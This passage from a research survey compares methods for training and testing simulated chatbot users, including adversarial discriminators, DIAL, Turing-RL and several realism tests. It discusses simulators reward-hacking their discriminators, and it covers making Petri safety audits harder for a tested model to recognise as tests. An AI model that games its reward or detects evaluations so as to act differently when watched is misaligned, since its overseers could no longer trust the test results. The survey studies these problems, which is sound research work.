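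They compared this method with four alternatives, two of which used a prompted language model as the discriminator. One of these discriminators rated each conversation's naturalness from 1 to 5, and the other tried to pick the real conversation from a pair. The first row of the table shows results for the fine-tuned simulator before any reinforcement learning.

| Naturalness reward | Task coverage | Naturalness pass rate | Score from a new discriminator | Valid conversations |
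|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 25.3% | 27.8% |
| None | 90.4% | 42.0% | 6.6% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| Prompted, ratings | 91.6% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| Prompted, pairs | 92.8% | 24.5% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Retrained discriminator | 88.0% | 71.8% | 9.4% | 46.2% |

A conversation passes the naturalness test if at least one of three held-out detectors scores it 50% or higher. One detector is a new discriminator trained on that simulator, another is trained on all the simulators, and the third is Pangram, a general detector of AI-written text. A valid conversation also covers at least 80% of its task, ends properly and avoids the basic faults.

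Retraining the discriminator instead of keeping it fixed raised the pass rate from 11.3% to 71.8%, while coverage stayed about the same. The fixed discriminator was worse than no naturalness reward because it directly rewarded unnatural behaviour. Without a naturalness reward, the simulator still lost some naturalness, but only as a side effect of learning to stay on task.

The comparison with the starting model is less favourable. The pass rate rose by less than four points, and only Pangram's average score improved, from 50.7% to 59.2%. The score from a new discriminator fell from 25.3% to 9.4%, and that from the detector trained on all the simulators fell from 50.7% to 36.1%. Gul and colleagues conclude that their method improves fidelity to the task without sacrificing naturalness. The pass rate supports this, but it requires a conversation to pass only one detector. Reinforcement learning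 also gave the simulator patterns that a discriminator trained on its output could recognise more easily. Retraining limited the decline in scores but did not prevent it.

Still, training made progress. Conversations that fooled the newest discriminator usually fooled the earlier ones too, and each new discriminator could recognise conversations from earlier steps as synthetic. If the simulator had been cycling through the same strategies, the newest discriminator would have accepted conversations that an older one had rejected. The distributions of message lengths and turn counts also stayed close to those of real users, whereas they drifted steadily away under the fixed and prompted discriminators.

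When Gul and colleagues removed the rewards for coverage and termination, coverage stayed at 89.8%. The discriminator was shown the task, and every real conversation completed its task because the researchers had extracted the task from it, so the discriminator learned to treat an unfinished task as a sign that a conversation was synthetic. A designer can therefore get some adherence from the discriminator by showing it the specification. But without the two rewards, only 30.3% of conversations ended properly, compared with 82.8% under the full reward.

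Gul and colleagues' poor results with prompted discriminators may be due to the model they used, Qwen3.5-9B. Even with the best of ten prompts, it picked the real conversation only 71% of the time in a test on hand-prepared examples. Simulators trained against it eventually wrote up to 400 words per turn.

### DIAL and the reward for a single message

Gul and colleagues' discriminator judges each conversation as a whole, so a simulated user gets the same reward for all five of its messages even if four are convincing and one is strange. DIAL, from Slingshot AI, has a more precise reward signal. Its simulator is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 160,000 real sessions with Ash, the company's mental health chatbot.

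The discriminator, a smaller Llama model, reads a session in order. After each user message, it estimates the probability p_t that the user is real, based on everything up to that point. The reward for a message is the change it causes in the log-odds:

$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

For example, a message that lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.30 gets a reward of −1.25. A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 gives −2.40, even though the probability falls by less, because the odds fall from 99:1 to 9:1.

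Each round of training then has four steps.

1. The current simulator generates sessions, and a new discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.
2. The discriminator finds the two messages with the lowest rewards in a session, and the simulator writes eight alternatives to each.
3. The method pairs the alternative with the highest reward with a worse message, and keeps the pair only if the better one has a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward.
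4. The simulator trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better message u⁺ more likely relative to the worse one u⁻.

For each pair, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{G_\theta(u^+)}{G_{\text{ref}}(u^+)}-\log\frac{G_\theta(u^-)}{G_{\text{ref}}(u^-)}\right]\right)$$

where G_ref is the simulator from the previous round and σ is the logistic function.

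The simulator cannot keep probing the discriminator during step 4 because the pairs are already fixed. DIAL argues that this naturally prevents reward hacking, meaning exploitation of flaws in the reward. Fixing the pairs does limit how much the simulator can exploit those flaws in one round, but the pairs can still include mistaken preferences, and the study doesn't test a discriminator that stays fixed across rounds. Each new discriminator is also trained on sessions from only the latest simulator, so an old tell could return once the discriminator no longer detects it. Gul and colleagues guard against this by making older data half of the mix. DIAL ran three rounds, which may be too few for such a cycle to appear.

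The discriminators became much less accurate over the three rounds, even though each one had trained on the simulator it was judging. The table gives their Matthews correlation (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect classification) and how often people picked the real session from a pair.

| Simulator | After turn 1 | After turn 5 | After turn 10 | People correct | Correlation with real fault rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
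| Fine-tuned only | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Round 1 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 64% | 0.69 |
| Round 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 56% | 0.82 |
| Round 3 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 55% | 0.78 |

If a discriminator makes both kinds of error equally often, its accuracy is (1 + M)/2, where M is the Matthews correlation. Accuracy after ten turns therefore fell from about 90% to about 67%. Longer sessions were still easier to recognise, so the simulator had removed most of the telltale signs in single messages but fewer of those that build up over a conversation.

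The human results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Four members of the team judged 100 pairs per simulator, and the drop from 67% to 55% is less than two standard errors. When the researchers resampled the judgements, they got the same ranking of all four simulators only about a fifth of the time.

Variety also increased, whereas it had decreased with early text generators. Fine-tuning on more data had made the simulator repeat common phrases. The share of distinct three-word sequences in a session rose from 0.87 before adversarial training to 0.95 after three rounds, compared with 0.97 for real users. These figures only measure repetition within a session, but in a separate comparison of all users' messages, the distribution had also moved closer to the real one.

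The last column of the table reports a test of usefulness. Fourteen versions of the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and GPT-5 counted the messages with faults, such as a cold reply or a repeated question. The correlation between these fault rates and the rates for real users rose from 0.53 to a peak of 0.82 in the second round. The mix of faults moved closer to the real mix through the third round, with the divergence falling from 0.67 at the start to 0.15.

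The size of the gain is very uncertain because the correlations are based on only 14 chatbots. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.83 for the first correlation and from 0.51 to 0.94 for the best one. A human reviewer agreed with only 45% of the faults that GPT-5 flagged in a sample of sessions. This low agreement matters less because GPT-5 labelled both the real and the simulated sessions, and many of its errors would affect both equally.

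DIAL also reports a simulated replication of an A/B test in which the company had tried and failed to reduce these faults. The simulation used the model from before the first round of adversarial training, so the result isn't evidence for that training. The simulation predicted that faults would rise in all three chatbots tested. With real users, they rose clearly in one and slightly in another, and fell slightly in the third.

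### Turing-RL and the capped reward

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a fixed, prompted discriminator, the kind that did badly for Gul and colleagues. Their method, Turing-RL, trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a particular person's next message, given some of that person's earlier conversations. The discriminator, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads the person's history, the current conversation and two possible replies, one from the real person and one from the simulator.

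The discriminator then gives a score s from 1 (the real person's reply is definitely the human one) to 7 (the simulator's reply is definitely the human one). A score of 4 means that it cannot tell. The reward is

$$r=\frac{\min\{s,5\}-1}{6}$$

In one training example, a user asked where rain comes from, and the assistant offered to explain the water cycle. The real user's next message was "is it safe to drink the rain", while the simulator wrote "What is the water cycle?" The discriminator gave the simulator's message a score of 3, for a reward of 1/3. It wrote that the question was a sensible continuation, but that this user typed in lowercase and often left out question marks.

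The cap at 5 exists because a reply that seems much more human than a real person's probably exploits the discriminator. Suppose the simulator's four attempts at a message score 3, 5, 6 and 7. Without the cap, the average is 5.25, so training makes the reply that scored 5 less likely and the one that scored 7 more likely. With the cap, the scores count as 3, 5, 5 and 5, so the last three replies rank equally and training discourages only the first.

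A cap at 4 would better match the goal of being indistinguishable, since a score of 5 already means that the simulator's reply seems more human than the real one. Wang and colleagues report seeing this kind of reward hacking in preliminary experiments, but their ablations vary the description of the user and leave the cap in place, so we don't know how much the cap helps or whether 5 is the best value.

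The cap was one of several protections. A length penalty applied to chat messages less than 0.6 times or more than 1.4 times as long as the real reply, which directly blocks the exploit that beat the fixed discriminator in 75 steps. The discriminator's prompt also sets penalties for copying earlier text, speaking from the wrong person's perspective, attacking a claim that nobody made and sounding like an assistant. Some of the instructions are very specific, such as a warning about unnatural uses of "'em", and may be patches for tricks that turned up in earlier runs. The four penalties are fairly weak, however, because the prompt applies their average. A reply with one decisive fault but otherwise equal to the real one drops only from 4 to 3.

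Wang and colleagues tested the simulators by asking 360 people to read a user's history and choose which of two replies the user had written. One simulator in the comparison was trained to match the content of the real reply.

| Training | Simulator chosen, chat | Simulator chosen, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

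On chat, Turing-RL did better than both alternatives, with p-values of 0.044 against fine-tuning and 0.022 against the content reward. On Reddit, it beat only fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, also gave Turing-RL the highest scores on both chat and Reddit. But Sonnet used the same criteria as the training discriminator, so its scores are only partly independent of the discriminator.

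On chat, people chose the simulator over the real user 57% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 62%), which is more often than chance. The cap was supposed to discourage this overshoot. Real users change the subject abruptly, as in the question about drinking rain, and a smoother follow-up may look more plausible to a stranger. A simulator that learns to meet that expectation could become more convincing while losing some of the oddness of real users.

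### Why two prompted discriminators gave opposite results

Gul and colleagues recommend against using prompted models to judge naturalness, while Turing-RL depends on one. Turing-RL's discriminator is much larger, with 397 billion parameters compared with 9 billion for the one Gul and colleagues tested. It was also given examples of the same person's writing, judged one reply at a time, and was used alongside the length penalty. The smaller discriminator judged whole conversations, where a simulator has many more ways to drift.

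The two studies also measured success differently. Gul and colleagues used trained detectors, which can pick up small statistical regularities across thousands of conversations, whereas Wang and colleagues used people and a prompted model. A simulator might convince people and still be easy for a trained detector to recognise. Training a new discriminator on Turing-RL's replies would test this, and would take little compute compared with training the simulator.

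### An attempt that never converged

Kissane and colleagues tried a more direct version of adversarial training while looking for ways to make Petri's user messages more realistic. The generator and discriminator both started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The generator received a short description of a WildChat message and wrote a message to fit it. The discriminator received the description and a message and answered "real" or "fake". The generator's reward was the log probability that the discriminator assigned to "real", and the two models took turns updating after every batch.

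Training was unstable and never converged, and the team soon gave up. They already had other generators that wrote fairly realistic messages, and realistic messages had not made whole audits harder to recognise. They thought a similar method could plausibly work with much more iteration, so the failure is weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

Several differences from the successful runs could explain the result, though Kissane and colleagues did not test them. The generator started as a chat assistant, without the fine-tuning on real user messages that the other three methods used, so the first batches may have been too easy for the discriminator to reject. The models also changed after every batch, whereas Gul and colleagues trained the simulator for 25 steps against each discriminator, and DIAL trains a new discriminator before each round. Updating this often meant the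 reward for a given message could change before the generator had learned much from it.

### Choosing a discriminator for training

| | Fixed, trained | Retrained | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One training run, then very cheap to use | A new training run each round | No training, but a call to a language model for every candidate |
| Real data | Thousands of conversations, once | The same, plus real conversations to set against each new batch | A few examples for ratings, or one real reply for every comparison |
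| Known failures | The simulator satisfied it within 75 steps with longer messages and fewer turns | Training can be unstable, and a new discriminator may still recognise the results | A weak model rewarded very long messages, and scores above those of real people needed a cap |

Retraining the discriminator takes relatively little compute. A round of DIAL took about 2.5 GPU-hours, including the simulator's update, compared with 55 for the initial fine-tuning. Turing-RL's discriminator needed no training, but three passes through the chat data with four candidates per message required about 50,000 calls to a model with 397 billion parameters. All of Wang and colleagues' training took about 1,680 GPU-hours on newer hardware, though that total includes their second dataset and the methods they used for comparison.

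Real data is the harder requirement. All three successful methods began by fine-tuning on thousands of real messages, and their discriminators needed additional real conversations for comparison. A researcher who needs synthetic fraud calls doesn't have this much data, unlike a company with a popular chatbot. A discriminator trained on only a few dozen real transcripts could memorise them and reject everything else. A prompted discriminator is the practical choice in that case. Using it to revise individual transcripts is probably safer than using it as a training reward, because its mistakes would not accumulate in the generator's weights.

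## How close the results come to real conversations

The realism score from a refinement loop is weak evidence that the conversations are realistic, because the loop revises them to raise that score. Tests that weren't used in the loop give better evidence. Researchers can compare synthetic conversations with real ones statistically, show them to people, train a new classifier on them, or use them for a task that would normally need real conversations. Most of the studies below examined conversations that no refinement loop had revised, so they show more about what each test can detect than about how well loops work.

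### Comparing a message with the original

In an early large comparison, *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave nine language models a user's first message and the chatbot's reply from ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, and had them write the user's next message. They then measured how closely these messages resembled the real ones on 21 features, including length, punctuation, politeness and topic.

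Every model's messages resembled real ones only weakly, and the wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. But 12 people who attempted the same task did no better on vocabulary, meaning or style, and were clearly better only on syntax. A poor match therefore doesn't prove that a message is unrealistic. For example, after a chatbot suggests a recipe, one real user may ask for a vegetarian version and another for a shopping list.

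The models were much worse than people at deciding when to stop. They could end the conversation instead of writing a message, but continued it between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time. All nine were worse than a coin flip at predicting the end of a conversation.

Comparing whole collections is fairer, because a synthetic message then only has to be about as common as similar messages are in real use.

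### Seventeen measures of customer calls

*Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2025; published in 2026 as *Mirage*) compared synthetic and real calls to contact centres in English, Spanish, French and Canadian French. GPT-4.1-mini wrote each synthetic call from a summary of a real one, its sequence of topics and a completed quality form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled real and synthetic calls on 17 measures, such as the sentiment of each turn and the coherence of the whole call. Two human annotators checked a sample of 972 labels, and their agreement with Claude was substantial on every measure.

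The study compared direct generation, which uses a single prompt, with two ways of refining its output. Chunked enhancement splits the draft into sections and rewrites each one, adding hesitations, transcription errors and randomly chosen sentiments. Characteristic-aware enhancement rewrites selected turns so that such features occur about as often as in real calls. Neither method uses a discriminator to judge whether the rewritten transcript is realistic. Devanathan and colleagues also adapted two published methods, NoteChat and ConvoGen.

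On eight of the 17 measures, none of the five methods matched real calls in any language. These measures were the sentiment of turns, hesitations and other disfluencies, transcription errors, formality and complexity of language, coherence, the agent's initiative, the agent's focus on solutions, and the balance between facts and emotions. The synthetic calls were more pleasant and orderly than the real ones.

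| Feature | Real calls | Synthetic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with positive sentiment | 5–6% | 15–25% |
| Turns in formal language | 15–20% | 40–50% |
| Disfluencies in the exchange between speakers | 15–30% | 1–6% |
| Agent turns that show little initiative | 20–30% | 4–15% |
| Calls with high coherence | 50–60% | nearly 90% |

The number of matches is only a rough guide, because a measure counted as a match if a statistical test found no significant difference, and such tests detect smaller differences when they have more data. The 50 test calls in each language contain many turns but only 50 emotional arcs (the customer's emotion at the start and end of the call). The English chunked calls failed to match on types of question, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.003, but matched on emotional arc with a divergence of 0.162. The larger figure may be partly noise, since there are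 64 possible arcs and even two sets of 50 real calls would differ.

By this count, refinement helped a little. Direct generation matched real calls in 10 of the 68 combinations of measure and language, chunked enhancement in 14, and characteristic-aware enhancement in 16. The divergences show more clearly where refinement helped. These are the English results, where 0 means identical distributions.

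| Measure | Direct | Chunked | Characteristic-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.526 | 0.116 | 0.270 |
| Disfluencies | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Transcription errors | 0.106 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Formality and complexity | 0.057 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Customer's emotional arc | 0.206 | 0.162 | 0.275 |
| Customer's sentiment arc | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.110 |

Refinement brought the features of individual turns closer to real calls and made the calls much less smooth. But in English, rewriting selected turns moved the customer's emotional and sentiment arcs further from real ones. The English result may be noise, since both arcs moved closer in Canadian French, but it is a plausible side effect of adjusting turns without a plan for the call.

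Direct generation followed the specified topics most closely in all four languages but also had the least realistic coherence. A call that works through its topics in order has high adherence but sounds too tidy. Using GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Haiku for the chunked method improved sentence complexity and readability in English, but none matched real calls on disfluencies or the agent's initiative. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

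Devanathan and colleagues also tested whether synthetic calls could replace real ones in developing an automated quality checker. The checker reads a call and answers questions such as whether the agent verified the customer's name. An optimiser improved the checker's prompt using examples from either real or synthetic calls, and the researchers tested the checker on 4,184 questions. Prompts developed on real calls scored 0.664 on macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight). Prompts developed on the best synthetic calls, which came from characteristic-aware enhancement, scored 0.598. The gap was larger in the other languages than in English.

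Some of this gap may come from synthetic calls that don't match the quality form's answers, rather than from poor realism. Each synthetic example kept the answer from the real call, so if the real agent verified the name but the synthetic agent didn't, the example trained the checker on a wrong answer. In a separate set of characteristic-aware calls, the score for reproducing the form's answers was 0.86 in English and 0.75 in Spanish.

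### Convincing messages in unconvincing conversations

In 50 sycophancy audits of Claude Sonnet 4, spread over five scenarios, researchers gave Petri's auditor a tool for writing user messages. The tool made first messages nearly as convincing as real ones, but whole audits were as easy to recognise as before because the judge still detected their harmful subjects and tidy narratives.

In principle, perfect turns add up to a perfect conversation. As before, P and Q are the distributions of real and synthetic conversations. If x_{<t} is everything before turn t, then

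$$\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_T)}{Q(x_1,\dots,x_T)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

If every turn had the right distribution given all the turns before it, each term would be zero and nobody could tell the synthetic conversations from real ones. But a loop that revises one turn at a time checks only whether that turn is plausible, and a plausible turn can still appear far too often compared with real conversations.

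Suppose that at each turn of a difficult conversation, 30% of real users become more upset, while the simulated user always does. Each simulated turn passes as realistic on its own, because many real users would react the same way. But over five turns, the user becomes more upset every time in only 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of real conversations and in every synthetic one. This pattern is over 400 times as common in the synthetic conversations, and a judge that reads the whole transcript can easily detect it.

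To fix this, the loop also needs a plan for the conversation, which the designer could take from real transcripts. Revising each turn more times would not fix it. The plan might have the user lose interest after the third turn, return to an earlier question, or leave without an answer. The critic could then check that each turn is plausible and follows the plan.

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, compared the realism of single generated messages with that of entire generated chats in technical support. They fine-tuned several small models on about 88,000 real chats and trained a new classifier for each model to distinguish its output from real text. In one test, the model wrote single customer messages within real chats. In the other, it wrote entire chats, playing both the customer and the support agent.

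| Simulator | Classifier accuracy, single messages | Classifier accuracy, whole chats |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 63.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 77.9% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 92.9% | 100% |

Gemma's single messages were the hardest to recognise as synthetic, but human judges rated its whole chats less realistic than Qwen's or Llama's. A designer who compared only single messages would therefore have chosen the wrong simulator. Some of the signs that a whole chat is synthetic must come from the simulated support agent, so the table overstates how much less realistic the simulated customers were in whole chats than in single messages.

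A simulated conversation can also have an unrealistic outcome even when every message is plausible. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulated customers chatting with a business, who might leave their contact details. About 51% of the real customers left theirs. When prompted general-purpose models played the customers, the rate ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%, depending on the model.

Chen and colleagues trained their own customer simulator with a reward for the whole conversation. The reward depended on how closely the rise and fall of the simulated customer's interest matched a real customer's, and on whether both ended at the same level. The simulator scored 11.4 F1 points higher than the best alternative at reproducing which customers left their details.

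### What 55% accuracy can establish

Human graders can take the place of a discriminator. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot, and developed a patient simulator with separate controls for clinical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and style. Fifteen graders tried to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones, and were right 55% of the time.

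That is close to guessing, but how much it establishes depends on the number of judgements. The 2,053 conversations are irrelevant to this, because they are the material behind the simulator rather than the sample in the test. For n independent judgements and an observed accuracy of a, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If each grader judged ten conversations, the interval would run from 47% to 63%, so the graders could have been guessing or could have had a useful ability to spot simulations. If each judged 100, it would run from about 52% to 58%, and the graders would be doing better than chance. The true interval would probably be wider in both cases, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

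A few graders can also be skilled even when the average is close to chance. If 12 of the 15 guessed at random and the other three were right 75% of the time, the average would be 55%. This matters for safety tests because a frontier model may be closer to the best grader than to the average one. Expertise can also help, since a nurse might notice an implausible set of symptoms that other readers would accept.

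*SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a similar test of its simulated users, with a known sample size. Four annotators made 312 judgements on 156 pairs. They took the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they were right 54% of the time. *SWE-Together* concludes that people generally can't tell the two apart, because the interval includes 50%, but at the interval's lower end annotators would be right almost 60% of the time.

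A stronger test would set a limit on annotators' accuracy in advance, such as 55%, and require the whole interval to fall below it. Neither *SWE-Together* nor the OSynth test, where readers were right 56.3% of the time, would pass.

*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) tested 44 virtual patients created with GPT-4o, and participants did worse than chance at identifying their replies. Yet an analysis of over 2,000 turns found that the virtual patients were more formal and used more consistent vocabulary, while human patients varied more in emotion. The participants may have expected real patients to be more articulate than they are.

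### Differences that people miss

Classifiers trained on examples distinguish real chats from synthetic ones far better than human readers do. In Veyret and colleagues' test, 16 volunteers compared chats in pairs, and overall they judged real chats and Qwen's almost equally realistic. The trained classifier told the same two kinds of chat apart with 97.7% accuracy.

The human evidence for this contrast is weak. The volunteers cast 333 votes across ten pairings, so only about 33 votes compared Qwen with real chats. The researchers had also replaced names and contact details in the real chats, which could have made those chats look odd. A difference between the classifier and human readers is still plausible, because the classifier learns from many labelled examples while a reader sees two chats at a time.

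In *ConvApparel*, the study of simulated shoppers, fine-tuning made a language model much better at telling real conversations from simulated ones. With only a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was right 57% of the time. After fine-tuning on several thousand examples, it was right 99% of the time and gave simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A simple classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words reached 92% accuracy.

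A loop that used the prompted version would be close to its stopping point from the start, even though a word-counting program could find the differences. Larger models with better prompts would probably do better than Flash-Lite. The gap was more than ordinary variation between people, because when the researchers split the real shoppers into separate groups, the groups' behaviour was statistically indistinguishable.

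A classifier can accurately separate real chats from simulated ones using differences that don't matter. If real customers type "ok" and simulated ones type "okay", it can separate them perfectly, but a chatbot will probably treat both the same. Veyret and colleagues tested for such superficial cues by translating every chat into polite English before training a word-based classifier. Its accuracy on Qwen's chats fell only from 97.5% to 96.1%, so spelling and slang were not the main cues. The remaining cues could be in what customers mention, which is more likely to affect a chatbot's replies.

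Ratings of style or coherence are poor substitutes for these tests. GPT-4o mini rated its own simulated customers 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and real customers 4.52, but the volunteers judged its chats the least realistic. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a study of trained user simulators, frontier models imitated users' style better than a 9-billion-parameter simulator, but the smaller model's conversations were harder for a judge to distinguish from real ones. The judge's accuracy on those conversations was still 38.7 points away from chance.

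### Simulated people as stand-ins

A simulator that is easy to tell apart from a real person can still change its behaviour in the same direction as people do. In *ConvApparel*, people shopped with either a helpful recommender or a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords and dwelt on trivia. The researchers trained simulators only on conversations with the helpful recommender and had them talk to the bad one. Like the real shoppers, these simulators showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations. A simulator that was given a prompt but no training stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

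A language model rated the frustration here, so the ratings measure what an observer would infer from the text. They correlated only weakly with the participants' own reports of their feelings (about 0.17 for both satisfaction and frustration). Human observers did no better, so much of what real shoppers feel never appears in a transcript.

Other studies measured how simulated users change the apparent performance of the system they talk to. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The simulators provided more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds.

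*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The agent did worse on hard tasks with simulated customers than with real people, and better on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the least accurate substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A difference of a few points between two agents could therefore come from the simulator.

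Replacing real people with simulated ones in training data can cause problems that appear later, in the trained model. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports that a screening model trained on simulated psychiatric patients was less accurate and less well calibrated than one trained on real respondents with matching total scores.

#### Training an assistant on simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) evaluated user simulators by what an assistant learned from them. They trained copies of a small assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on real users' messages from WildChat.

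The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply at each turn. The table shows their preferences alongside language-model judges' scores for the assistants' conversations with each simulator.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Win rate against untrained assistant, real people |
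|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained on role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained on fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested on the role-playing user. With real people, training against the role-playing user had no detectable benefit (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), while training against the fine-tuned user had a clear one (54.3% to 61.8%). Testing the assistants on the fine-tuned user would have revealed this difference without recruiting anyone, on the same principle as using a held-out discriminator.

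Suh and colleagues also tested partial improvements to the role-playing user on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. An assistant that practiced with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained assistant in 55.4% of comparisons. This rose to 59.9% when each practice conversation opened with a real user's message, and to 61.3% when the simulated user instead had a random personality, such as an impatient one. An assistant that practiced with the fine-tuned user won 68.4%. Real opening messages therefore helped here, unlike in the Petri audits, but the simulated turns that followed still limited the benefit.

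Doubling the size of the fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%, but a larger role-playing model was not significantly better for training than a smaller one. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like real users.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of realism, because the fine-tuned user was also vaguer and less cooperative, and an assistant might learn more from any difficult partner. A deliberately difficult but unrealistic simulator would be a useful control. The study with real people was limited to writing tasks and a 3-billion-parameter assistant. On WildBench, the choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

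### Comparing the tests

The tests give very different impressions of how close synthetic conversations are to real ones, partly because they measure different senses of realism.

| Test | Sense of realism | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders (Matos and colleagues; *SWE-Together*) | Whether a single transcript can pass for real | People were right 54–55% of the time |
| First messages and whole audits in Petri | Whether a single message or transcript can pass for real to one judge | First messages improved from 23% to 47%, whole audits did not |
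| Seventeen measures of calls (Devanathan and colleagues) | Whether the collection matches on chosen features | Eight measures failed for every method and language |
| Trained classifiers (Veyret and colleagues; *ConvApparel*) | Whether the collection matches on any feature the classifier can learn | Accuracy of 97.7% or more on whole conversations |
| Agents with simulated and real customers (Seshadri and colleagues) | Whether a system under test behaves as it would in real use | Success varied by up to 9 points with the simulator |
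| Assistants trained on simulators (Suh and colleagues) | None directly, but whether lessons from simulated users carry over to real ones | Win rates of 50.6% and 58.1% with real people |

*ConvApparel*'s test with a bad recommender belongs partly in the second group and partly with the tests of behaviour. It measures whether simulated shoppers as a group change in the same way as real ones when the system changes, but not whether the system itself behaves normally.

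The most consistent finding across the tests is that simulated people are too cooperative, too formal and too patient, whether they are calling a contact centre, shopping for clothes or asking an agent to change an order. Training pushes most chat models toward these same traits, which may be why using a larger model or asking it to "be realistic" often helps little.

Real data helped more consistently. Fine-tuned simulators beat prompted ones in the studies of support chats and assistant training. In *ConvApparel*, even showing the model three similar real conversations at each turn made it behave more like people. OSynth's loop gives its generator a real excerpt for a similar purpose, but one excerpt can show how people interrupt each other but not how often. For that, the generator or its designer needs statistics from many conversations.
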